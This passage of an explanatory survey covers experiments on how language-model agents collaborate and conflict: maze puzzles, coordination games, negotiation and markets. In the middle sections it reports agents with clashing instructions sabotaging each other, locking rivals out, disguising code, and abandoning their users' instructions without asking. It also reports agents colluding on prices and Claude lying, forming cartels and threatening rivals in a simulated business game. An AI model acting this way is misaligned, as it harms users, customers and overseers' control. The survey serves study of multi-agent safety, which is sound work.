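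The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the pair ends 2 steps from the goal, it scores 6/8, or 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of themselves. Half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map, and about a third did noticeably worse when they had to combine two half-maps. But almost all of them did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Since one agent could usually combine the maps, most of the loss came from having to combine them through conversation.

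One failure happened between two copies of Grok-3 in a maze that started at (1,1) and ended at (5,5). The first copy wrote coordinates as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row).

| Cell | First copy's map | Second copy's map |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | open | hidden |
| Row 2, column 1 | hidden | wall |

When the first copy reported that (1,2) was open, it meant the cell in row 1, column 2. The second copy took this to be the cell in column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall. The cell the first copy meant was hidden on the second copy's map, so the second copy could not check the report. The first copy made matters worse by also reporting (2,1) as open, although that cell was hidden from it.

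The agents could not detect the misunderstanding from the start or the goal, because swapping the numbers in (1,1) or (5,5) changes nothing. Swapping also leaves the other cells on the diagonal unchanged, but it misplaces the remaining 30 of the 36 cells in a 6 × 6 maze. If the goal had been at (5,3), the agents would have disagreed about where they were going and might have noticed the problem at once.

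Copies of the same model can use incompatible conventions if each copy picks its own. Suppose a model writes coordinates as (row, column) 80% of the time and as (column, row) otherwise, and each copy chooses independently. Two copies will then clash 32% of the time. The model will clash 68% of the time with a different model that writes (row, column) only 20% of the time, but only 20% of the time with one that always writes (row, column). Mixing models can therefore make a clash more or less likely, depending on how often each model uses each order. A model that explains its coordinates in the first message avoids the problem with any partner that reads carefully.

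### Who speaks first

The opening message mattered in mixed pairs. OpenAI's o3 usually began by explaining its coordinates, describing its map and asking for the missing cells, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but not its coordinates. Together they scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's style and planned one move at a time without first working out the whole map.

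Davidson and colleagues used this in a *relay*. They let o3 write the opening message and then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. This one message greatly improved the weaker model's results. o3 had seen only half the map and could not have revealed the route, so the benefit must have come largely from setting up the conversation well. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models helped less, especially after they had talked for a long time.

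Most mixed pairs scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, and a pair could score lower than even the weaker model did with its own copy. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and GPT-4.1-mini, for example, each did better with a copy of themselves than they did together. Their joint score fell below the weakest-member baseline, which is a sign of a clash. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1 but did well with Gemini-2.5-flash, a model from its own family. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 paired with either Gemini-2.5-flash or GPT-4.1 scored higher than both members did with their own copies, though the difference was within the margin of error.

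Same-model pairs had 40% lower odds of disagreeing than mixed pairs, but their disputes were just as likely to be about strategy or the meaning of terms. Disagreement can be useful. In one exchange, Gemini-2.5-flash wrongly objected to a move, and Grok-3-mini went back over what each could see until Gemini accepted the correction.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The experiment also used a single kind of puzzle.

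### A predictor that carries over to mixed pairs

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the maze experiment to 32 puzzles and 11 models. Each puzzle involves finding a path, working out relationships such as a family tree, or making a plan that satisfies several constraints, such as a meeting schedule. The *collaboration tax* is the score a model gets alone with the full puzzle minus the score two copies of it get together when each has half the puzzle.

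The weakest models lost about half their score when they had to collaborate. Stronger models lost less, and on the constraint puzzles two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one working alone. As in the mazes, a single agent had little trouble combining the information, keeping 93% to 99% of its score when it received the two halves separately.

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four mistakes: an agent states something that neither half of the puzzle supports, an agent fails to ask its partner for a missing fact, the pair never writes down their combined information, or one agent accepts an answer without working through it again. In a team of two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one agent made the first mistake when it listed the walls on its street map with rows and columns swapped, so a wall at (3,1) became a wall at (1,3). Its partner corrected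 other coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around obstacles that did not exist.

When the prompt included an instruction against each omission, same-model pairs recovered about 38% of the tax. They took 15.9 turns on average, down from 18.2, so longer conversations do not explain the improvement.

The most useful finding for mixed pairs is that their tax can be partly predicted from data on same-model pairs. Sun and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates the tax, as a share of the solo score, from the model, the type of puzzle and features of the conversation, including message length, how much of its own half each agent reveals, and how often the agents express agreement or disagreement. On same-model pairs, it explained 47.5% of the variation across puzzles not used to fit it. When fitted only on same-model pairs and applied to mixed ones, it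 explained 41%. A regression fitted on mixed pairs explained 35%, so the same-model data, which were more plentiful, were at least as good a guide.

This is the clearest result in these experiments that carries over from homogeneous to mixed teams. It suggests that conversations fail for much the same reasons in both, and the four omissions also distinguished failed conversations from successful ones in the mixed pairs. But more than half of the variation remains unexplained. The regression also could not predict the size of the tax for a model outside its training data, only which puzzles would have a larger tax for that model. All four models in the mixed pairs were among the eleven in the training data, so a developer could not rely on the regression for a newly released model.

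Each mixed pair combined the weak GPT-4.1-nano with a strong model. Sun and colleagues mainly compared each pair with its better member, but their figures also allow a comparison with the mean.

| Strong partner | Two copies of it | Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Mean | Mixed, strong model first | Mixed, weak model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 0.611 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
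| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.352 | 0.642 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.352 | 0.577 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

(The main text describes the single-model figures as scores of same-model pairs, while an appendix defines them as solo scores. If they are solo scores, the mean for same-model pairs is probably lower still and the mixed pairs look even better against it.)

All six arrangements beat the mean, by 0.06 to 0.15, but fell short of the better member. A team with two copies of each model would therefore do better in mixed pairs, but a developer who can choose any models would do better with two copies of the strong one. The likely reason is that one good reasoner can solve most of these puzzles once it has the facts, so the weak partner only needs to report its half of them accurately.

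The order effect from the mazes did not reappear. GPT-5 did better when its weak partner started, and for the other two pairs the order made almost no difference. The advice to let the stronger model speak first is therefore based on the maze results and may not hold for other tasks.

### Acting together in a survival game

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) had models carry out a plan together, rather than only agree on the answer to a puzzle. Their benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which three agents gather materials, trade, make tools and fight monsters across nine levels. Each agent sees only its surroundings and some information about its teammates. They can send messages to the whole team and keep private notes.

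Some jobs need several agents. In a *synchronous* task, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. In a *handover*, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. The game randomly sets which rocks, monsters and buildings require which kind of cooperation, so the agents can't rely on a fixed routine. Each agent also specialises as a warrior, forager or miner. On the hard setting, a specialist always succeeds at its own kind of job, while other agents succeed at that job one time in ten.

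The benchmark scores coordination tasks separately from base tasks, which a single agent can do. Each score is a percentage of the highest possible reward. The team gets credit for each achievement only once, no matter which member unlocks it.

Same-model teams scored poorly on the hard setting, and teams that did well on base tasks did not always coordinate well. Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro led the 13 models with 17.5% on coordination and 13.8% on base tasks. Their coordination score was about the same as that of agents trained in the game for a billion steps. Three copies of GPT-5.4 came second on base tasks with 11.8%, but scored only 4.2% on coordination, lower than much smaller Gemma models. They traded resources more than any other team but rarely turned those trades into joint achievements. Three of the researchers played one session, which lasted 455 of a possible 10,000 steps,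 and scored 18.9% and 24.4% on the two measures.

Communication mattered most. When Tessera and colleagues switched off messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 8.8 to 3.8. Scores on base tasks changed much less. Gemini used 36% of its messages to coordinate timing, compared with 22% for Gemma. Gemini also planned further ahead. Some of its private notes assigned an action to each coming turn, such as moving west on turn 10 and delivering wood on turn 11, while Gemma's were mostly one-line descriptions of the current situation.

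### Is it the mixture or the weakest member?

Tessera and colleagues then ran six mixed teams on the hard setting and compared each with the mean of its members' same-model scores. All six fell below this baseline on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. On base tasks, five of the six were above it, and the average gain was 1.1 points.

Those averages suggest that different models coordinate badly, but the mean may be the wrong baseline for tasks that need every team member. The next table gives each mixed team's coordination score, calculated from the reported differences, alongside the other two baselines. Roles are listed in the order warrior, forager, miner.

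| Mixed team | Its score | Weakest member's model | Mean of the three | Best member's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 5.9 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B | 7.3 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen 27B | 7.4 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B, Qwen 27B | 3.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 5.0 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 17.5 |
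| Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B, Gemini | 8.6 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 17.5 |

Three teams did clearly better than three copies of their weakest member. Two scored 0.5 and 0.2 points below that baseline, well within the margin of error, and only the fifth team fell far below it. On average the mixed teams scored 6.3, much closer to the weakest members' 5.6 than to the mean of 9.6. So a weak member holding the others back could explain most of the shortfall, without any clash between models.

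A mixed team should score somewhat below the mean of its members' same-model scores even if no member holds the others back. Suppose a joint action succeeds only if all three agents do their part, and each model does so with a fixed probability $p$, whoever its partners are. Three copies of one model succeed with probability $p^3$, and a mixed team with probability $p_1 p_2 p_3$. The mixed team's expected score is then the geometric mean of the three same-model scores, which is never higher than the ordinary mean. For Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 31B, it is $\sqrt[3]{17.5 \times 4.2 \times 8.8}$, or about 8.6, compared with an ordinary mean of 10.2. Over all six teams, this effect explains about 0.9 points of the 3.3-point shortfall. The rest could arise because the weakest member has more influence than this calculation allows, or because the agents fail to understand one another.

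The fifth team is the best evidence for a real clash between models. Three copies of Gemma 26B scored 9.5 and three of Gemma 31B scored 8.8. With Gemini as the warrior, the score fell to 5.0, below the 95% confidence interval for either Gemma model, even though Gemini is a much better coordinator. Perhaps Gemini planned joint actions turn by turn and the Gemma agents did not keep to the schedule. Tessera and colleagues suggest differences in communication and planning as possible causes, but they did not test them. One test would be to give a mixed team a common format for plans and see whether the loss shrinks.

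The sixth team had the same three models in different roles, with Gemini as the miner, and scored 8.6. Changing the roles raised the score by 3.6 points, more than the average loss from mixing. Both figures are uncertain because each team had only ten runs (twenty for the all-Gemma team), and Tessera and colleagues treat the results on mixed teams as preliminary.

The improvement on base tasks also depends on the baseline. The mixed teams averaged 10.1%, above the mean of 9.0% but below the 12.4% that copies of the best member achieved, and no mixed team beat its best member's model. One agent's achievement on a base task counts for the whole team, so a strong member can raise the score without help, whereas coordination tasks need more than one agent. This may explain why a mixed team's base score rises towards its best member's and its coordination score falls towards its weakest member's.

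### When a different partner breaks a deadlock

Identical agents have particular trouble when they must choose different things at the same time and cannot talk. *Theory of Scene* (2026), by Yuan, Fang and colleagues, studies this in a simple game where two agents must take all eight targets within ten steps. They choose simultaneously and cannot send messages. Some targets count only if exactly one agent chooses them, and others only if both agents choose them in the same step.

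Two agents that choose from the same probabilities cannot split up reliably. With eight targets left, they collide at least one time in eight, even if they choose completely at random. If they never collide, they finish in four steps, with 8, 6, 4 and then 2 targets to choose from. The chance of this is at most

$$\frac78 \times \frac56 \times \frac34 \times \frac12 \approx 0.27$$

Language models do not choose at random, so two copies often pick the same obvious target, collide, reconsider in the same way and collide again. Predicting the partner's choice does not reliably prevent this, because an agent tends to reproduce its own reasoning when it imagines what its copy will do. When the agents had to split up, these predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

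Yuan and colleagues compared several reasoning methods, which they gave to the agents as prompt instructions. One agent used Qwen3.5-35B, and its partner used either the same model or Gemma 4 26B, which is from another family. The table gives success rates in percent. It also includes results for two copies of Gemma, so that the mixed pair can be compared with both same-model pairs.

| Method | Must split: Qwen pair | Gemma pair | Mixed | Must meet: Qwen pair | Gemma pair | Mixed |
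|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action (ReAct) | 40.7 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Take the option that stands out | 47.3 | 34.0 | 65.3 | 42.0 | 86.7 | 58.0 |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3 | 94.0 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 91.3 | 77.3 |
| Predict the partner's action | 72.7 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Infer the partner's intention | 68.7 | 62.7 | 84.7 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
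| Test hypotheses about the partner | 66.0 | 75.3 | 82.7 | 62.0 | 96.7 | 75.3 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When the agents had to split up, the mixed pair beat both same-model pairs with five of the first six methods. Two of these gains, of 18 and 16 points over the better same-model pair, are too large to attribute to chance. When the agents had to meet, the mixed pair always scored between the two same-model pairs. The advantage in splitting up is consistent with Amir and colleagues' theorems, in which a difference between agents helps when they need to do different things.

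The gain from mixing models again depends on the baseline. Yuan and colleagues measure each gain against two copies of Qwen. The method that rejects arbitrary conventions gains the most, with its average success across all settings rising from 53.3% to 82.2%. But two copies of Gemma also reach 82.2% with this method, so replacing both copies of Qwen with Gemma would have worked as well as mixing the two models.

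With a weaker partner, Qwen3.5-9B, no method's average was significantly higher than with two copies of the larger Qwen model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a different partner helps only if it is also capable. But when the agents had to split up, those that tested hypotheses about each other succeeded 89.3% of the time with this partner, compared with 66.0% for two copies of the larger model and 82.7% for two copies of the smaller one. The weaker model still broke the deadlock in that setting, but its errors made the pair do worse when the agents had to meet and in scenes with both kinds of target.

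Two copies of the same model can break a deadlock by using different methods to choose their actions. Yuan and colleagues paired two copies of Qwen, one of which took the most useful action while the other predicted its partner's choice. They split up successfully 97.3% of the time, far more often than pairs in which both agents used the same method. When the copies swapped methods but kept their labels, the rate fell to 74.0%, so the outcome also depended on which agent used which method.

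In the paper's own method, Theory of Scene, each agent is told to work out from what both can see whether a target needs one agent or two, and to put the targets in an order that the other agent could also derive. Both agents take the first target in that order if they must meet, and each takes the share that goes with its role if they must split up. This worked almost perfectly for two copies of Qwen (99.6% on average) and for Qwen paired with Gemma (100%) or with the weaker Qwen (98.2%). A method developed for identical agents therefore carried over to mixed pairs with almost no loss, at least when both agents could see the same scene and follow the same instructions.

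The method needs some difference between the agents, but a very small one is enough. When two copies received the same description and their output had no randomness, they split up successfully in 0.7% of episodes. Labelling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. The label serves the same purpose as the agent index in Zhong and colleagues' game.

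## Experiments with agents given conflicting goals

Language models that share a goal may fail because they misunderstand each other, but models acting for different users can have reason to fight, or to make a deal that harms someone else, even when they understand each other perfectly. In recent experiments, agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged each other, agreed to keep prices high, and got worse deals for their users when the other side had a stronger model. Some of the fiercest conflict was between copies of the same model, so conflict does not require a mix of models.

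### Three copies and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test that gave three agents incompatible instructions. The agents in each run were copies of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Each agent was told to move the same Python program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program was on a machine that all three could control, so each could overwrite the others' work. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

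Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised their own code so that it would survive. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **force**, if one agent locked the others out;
- **passivity**, if all but one agent refused to continue;
- **truce**, if all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict;
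- **no settlement**, if the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, so only two or three runs had one of the other three outcomes. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it counts only the final outcome. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first ended the conflict by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce.

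### What the test isolates

The agents in each run were identical, so differences in training cannot explain the conflict. Giving the agents different instructions and not telling them about each other was enough to cause it, at least on a shared machine where each agent could undo the others' work.

The test does not separate the effect of conflicting languages from the effect of the agents not knowing about the conflict. Three agents that all had to use Rust might also have overwritten each other's work if they didn't know about each other, and agents with different languages might have asked for help at once if they had known about the clash from the start. Anthropic would need to run both versions to measure how much each cause contributed.

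The test also doesn't show whether mixing models would make the conflict better or worse. Identical agents may escalate in the same way at the same time, much as the identical pairs in Yuan and colleagues' study kept choosing the same target. A different model might break the pattern by backing down first. But a truce requires every agent to agree, so a single Opus 4.6 agent might keep two Mythos 5 agents from reaching one.

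The results also do not show how often such conflicts happen in practice. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in deployed agents, but *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers built both the conflict and the unrestricted access into the test.

### Are more capable models better coordinated?

Anthropic concludes that "Models more capable in execution are not necessarily more coordinated" and that they can use force sooner. Its main evidence is that the Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating. Locking out a rival takes technical skill, but a truce also requires an agent to recognise that its rival may simply have different instructions. A model could get better at locking rivals out without getting better at recognising this.

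Hammond and colleagues' concern that greater capability may worsen conflict is reasonable, but the experiment gives it mixed support. Some capable models used force effectively, but they also tended to stop fighting. The newer models generally settled sooner than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce. All the models come from Anthropic, so changes in training could explain the improvement just as well as greater capability could.

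How long the agents take to reach a truce also matters. If the program served paying customers, a ten-minute lockout could do serious damage even if the agents later apologised and restored everything.

Anthropic suspects that agents are more likely to reach a good settlement if they consider what the others want and are willing to stop and ask a person. The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. A stronger test would be to prompt the older models to do both and see whether they reach more truces.

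### Whom the truce served

In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict in writing and asked a person to step in. This left the choice of language to the people who had given the instructions.

In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the best version. In one run, the Rust agent proposed this contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to seem to pick favourable measures. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions.

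*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that this truce failed two of the three users. That is a little too harsh, because one program could not be moved entirely to three languages, so any outcome would have disappointed at least two users. The stronger objection is that the agents decided what mattered without asking the users. A user might want Go because the company's engineers know it, and a performance test doesn't measure that. Anthropic counts an ending as a truce whether or not the users kept control of the decision, so the 98% figure does not show how often they did.

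The commentary recommends rules that agents cannot change, including limited access to shared machines, an automatic stop when instructions clash, and an independent check that the result is what the user wanted. Limited access would prevent many of the lockouts, but someone would still have to choose a language.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson says that training agents to handle such clashes involves a trade-off. An agent that holds too firmly to its task may take extreme action against anyone in its way, while one that gives up its task too readily may join a group in doing something harmful. The Go and TypeScript agents erred in both directions, first fighting for their instructions and then abandoning them without asking their users.

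### Sellers who agree on a price

Agents can also coordinate very well at the expense of people outside the group. In the same paper, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. All sold the same product and paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit.

In this kind of game, customers go to the cheapest seller. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for an item, and 100 customers each want one. If every seller charges 15, each serves 25 customers and earns 125. If one seller cuts its price to 14, it serves all 100 and earns 400. The others then have reason to go even lower, which pushes the price towards 10.

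Repetition can prevent this, as it did for the two robots that helped each other in every round. If one price cut would end all future profit, keeping the price at 15 is worthwhile when $125/(1-\gamma) \ge 400$, so $\gamma$ must be at least about 0.69. With eight sellers, each seller's share is smaller, and $\gamma$ must be at least about 0.84. An agreement should therefore be harder to keep as the group grows.

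When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under full competition. Anthropic does not report how far the price stayed above cost, which would help distinguish collusion from competition.

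This would be a success if only the sellers' total reward counted. In the example, four sellers that hold the price at 15 earn 500 between them, all of it from customers who could have paid 10. Measuring how well agents cooperate therefore also requires deciding whose gains and losses count.

Anthropic thinks the similarity of the agents contributed to the collusion, since they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. This seems plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with sellers running on different models. Similarity can also hurt the agents themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does worse if all players defect, the agents could communicate but still defected at the same time. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it received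 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs.

Training may also affect how agents compete. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without that training.

### When one side has a stronger negotiator

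Two people who bargain through agents have conflicting goals even if both want a deal, because every dollar off the price helps the buyer and costs the seller. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested what happens when the agents also differ in ability. They had nine language models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. They used 50 products with five budgets for each, and ended any negotiation that reached 30 rounds.

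One experiment measured the disadvantage of having a weaker agent by comparing seven pairings on 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
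| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The user with the weaker agent lost in every case, and sellers lost more than buyers. The retail price may explain part of this difference. Two strong agents settle about 6% below it, so a weak buyer that gets no discount overpays by only about 6.5%, while a weak seller can lower its price much further before reaching its cost.

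Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as a loss of profit for weak sellers, but the percentages refer to the price paid, and the loss of profit is larger. If an item costs the seller $80,000 and a strong agent would sell it for $100,000, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20,000 to $6,000, or by 70%. The full tournament also showed a large difference in profit. As a seller, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 completed more of its deals.

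The table also leaves out some of the worst failures. Across all the negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%. Some weak buyers kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named its lowest price. Others revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns parties that use their private information to their own advantage, which these buyers failed to do.

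### A market with real belongings

The models in that study are now old, and no real person gained or lost anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar disadvantage with newer models and real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then traded without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

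In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the average price was about $20. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

The deals were not random, so if Opus agents also found better opportunities, the price differences may overstate their bargaining skill. Still, the difference in the number of deals and both price effects were statistically significant. Instructions to negotiate aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions.

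People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. This split could easily be due to chance, but the sample was so small that only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been significant. The fairness ratings are better evidence, though the participants were colleagues in a friendly trial and might have judged a commercial market more harshly.

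### One model on both sides of the market

A market can work badly even when no agent has a stronger model than the others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated markets in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold for businesses such as restaurants. It compared markets run with different models, so its main results concern differences in role and information more than differences in ability.

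A customer benefits only if a purchase meets every requirement. Suppose a customer wants an outdoor table and a meal that costs $20 on average. In the simulation, getting both is worth twice the meal's average price, or $40. A customer who pays $18 and gets both is $22 better off, while one who pays $18 for the same meal without the outdoor table is $18 worse off.

When the shopping agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. With an ordinary search, customers did worse when the agents had more options. In one market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses,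 regardless of how many they could choose from.

The agents also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. Customers accepted poor deals as a result, and businesses with better offers lost sales if they replied too late.

### Unfamiliar partners with their own interests

The negotiation studies reward an agent for getting a better price. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, instead tested whether agents could find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners. They report on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation:

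- friends choose a pub, although they prefer different ones;
- merchants haggle over prices;
- workers decide whether to join a strike;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play a series of games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The choice of pub has much the same structure as the drone and crawler's choice of route.

The final tests used scenarios and partners that the teams had not seen. In some scenarios, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent and the rest followed another strategy. In others, the submitted agent was in the minority. Partners could be stubborn, generous to everyone, or cooperative only with those who cooperated.

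The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that set the best agents apart from the baseline.

These results show how hard it was to cooperate with strangers who had their own interests, but they are limited evidence about mixed teams. The average combines scenarios where the agent was mostly among copies of itself with those where it was mostly among strangers, so readers cannot tell from it which kind was harder. Every entry also used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. Entrants could change only the surrounding code, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation, so the agents differed in policy but not in model.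 Smith and colleagues say that some failures came from the model itself, and newer models may do considerably better.

Some partners may also lie. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout saw a different part of the scene, with some overlap, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the liar by comparing reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right routing decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. The agent needed the overlap between scouts because it could not check a report about something only the liar could see. In a mixed team, the member with a unique sensor may therefore be both the most useful source and the hardest to check.

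## Observations of deployed systems

In nearly all the experiments so far, one group of researchers chose the agents, set their goals and kept the records. Deployed systems have real stakes and independent developers, who write programs for their own purposes without knowing which other programs these will meet. Observing these systems can show how independent programs fail together, but it can seldom establish that the differences between them were the cause, because nobody reruns the same events with a homogeneous team and the records are incomplete. Sometimes the records don't even show who was acting. On Moltbook, a social platform that millions of AI agents joined in 2026, people were often directing the agents behind the scenes, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*.

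### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million book

In spring 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at well over a million dollars each. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

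About once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price was $p$ before a round, it was

$$1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times p \approx 1.2684\,p$$

afterwards. The price therefore rose by about 27% per round and doubled roughly every three rounds.

These rules reproduce the recorded prices almost exactly. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the first two prices as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, and the second is 1.270589 times the first. (Eisen's remark that they were $400,000 apart is a little low, as the gap was about $468,000.)

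| bordeebook's price | Calculated from the rules | Reported by Eisen |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 rounds | $3,536,675.16 | $3,536,675.57 |
| After 10 rounds | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

The remaining differences are small enough to come from rounding the multipliers. The second price was the peak, reached on April 18. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. From there, prices would have taken about 51 more rounds to return to the peak under the same rules.

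Neither rule would keep raising prices on its own. If a rival kept its price at $100, profnath's program would set its price at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06, and neither would change after that. Each rule also makes sense for the seller using it. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He thinks bordeebook probably had no copy, so it needed a margin to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere and relied on its good reviews to attract a buyer.

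Although the sellers were competitors, not a team, their programs show how a rule can behave differently with a copy of itself than with a different rule. Two sellers using profnath's rule would lower the price by about 0.3% per round. Two using bordeebook's rule would raise it by 61%, much faster than the actual pair did. The price rises whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, so it could explode even if both sellers used the same program. Testing each program against a copy of itself would have exposed the danger in bordeebook's but not in profnath's. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, whatever the other one did.

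### Trading programs with different aims

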